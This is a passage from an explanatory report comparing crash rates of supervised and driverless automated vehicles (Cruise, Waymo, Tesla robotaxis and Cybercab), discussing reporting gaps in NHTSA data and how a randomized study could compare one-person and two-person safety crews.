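| Cruise without a driver, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Supervised prototypes crashed about as often as Uber drivers, which is reassuring for a programme testing unfinished software. The Uber drivers' true rate was probably higher, since they may not have reported every scrape. The test car was stationary in half of the supervised crashes, and the safety driver usually had little chance to prevent those crashes.

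Drivers had disengaged the ADS just before 26 of the 145 crashes. These drivers had presumably noticed a problem but acted too late, or made it worse. Chen and Shladover count these 26 crashes as crashes of the automated system, and would have counted the Mountain View crash the same way. They also note that takeovers that prevented a crash produced no crash report.

Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as the supervised cars, but the supervised rate combines four companies' software and doesn't show how often Cruise's own cars crashed under supervision. Safety drivers could have been preventing most of Cruise's crashes, but this comparison can't confirm it. Waymo had only 14 crashes, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 24 per million miles. Driverless and supervised rates are also hard to compare because driverless cars drove more at night,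 when traffic was lighter, and a company is more likely to remove the driver once it trusts the software.

Researchers have since studied far more driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than expected from human benchmarks. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. Both studies compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, so they don't measure what a safety driver would have added. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare supervised and driverless cars running the same software on the same roads.

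### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. Lin and colleagues add that some reports are incomplete or unverified and that several may describe the same crash.

Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months of its Austin service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had safety monitors aboard. Fortune estimated that they had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or about 57,000 miles per crash. By its estimate, they crashed about eight times as often as the average American driver.

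That comparison is too harsh on Tesla in one way, because NHTSA's order covers very minor crashes, which human drivers often don't report. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists a collision while reversing at 6 mph alongside a collision with a cyclist. The comparison is too lenient in another way, because the monitors prevented an unknown number of crashes, as Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* points out.

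A newer count in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles from late January to September 2026, so they had about 12 crashes per million miles, compared with 17.5 for cars with monitors. This difference doesn't show that monitors made the cars less safe. The driverless cars ran later software, Tesla chose where to use them, and the monitored mileage is an estimate. With so few crashes, chance alone could also easily produce a difference this large.

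In five of Tesla's crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took control. Tesla still reported the automated system as engaged in all five. Waymo, by contrast, had recorded a crash in Mountain View as manual driving although it happened seconds after a takeover. Anyone comparing how well people and software drive therefore has to read the description of each crash as well as the driving mode the company reported.

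Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened with a test driver aboard, according to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Those cars were on higher-speed tests, which probably explains the injuries better than the driver's presence does. Companies use safety drivers in the cars they trust least and on the most difficult drives, so supervised cars can have a worse record even when the drivers prevent many crashes.

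### Comparing one-person and two-person crews

The same problem affects any comparison of crew sizes, since a company like Aurora uses pairs on new routes and lone drivers with mature software. Suppose pairs supervise software that fails every 1,000 miles and miss 5.5 percent of its failures, while lone drivers supervise software that fails every 10,000 miles and miss 10 percent. The pairs would have an uncorrected failure about every 18,000 miles, and the lone drivers one every 100,000. The pairs would look more than five times worse, even though the lone drivers miss nearly twice the share of failures.

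None of the crash studies described here separates cars with one person from cars with two. A company could make this comparison with records it already has. It could simulate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did, and publish the number of contacts each kind of crew prevented, along with the miles, software version and type of road. Those figures would still leave out harmless failures that nobody noticed.

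A fairer test would randomly assign one or two people to cars with the same software on the same routes. With the miss rates in the example, the company would need about 550 failures for each kind of crew to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At one failure every 10,000 miles, the crews would have to drive 11 million miles in total, more than the four developers in San Francisco drove under supervision in three years. A company could stage the same number of failures on a closed track or in a simulator within weeks, but the crews would know to expect them.
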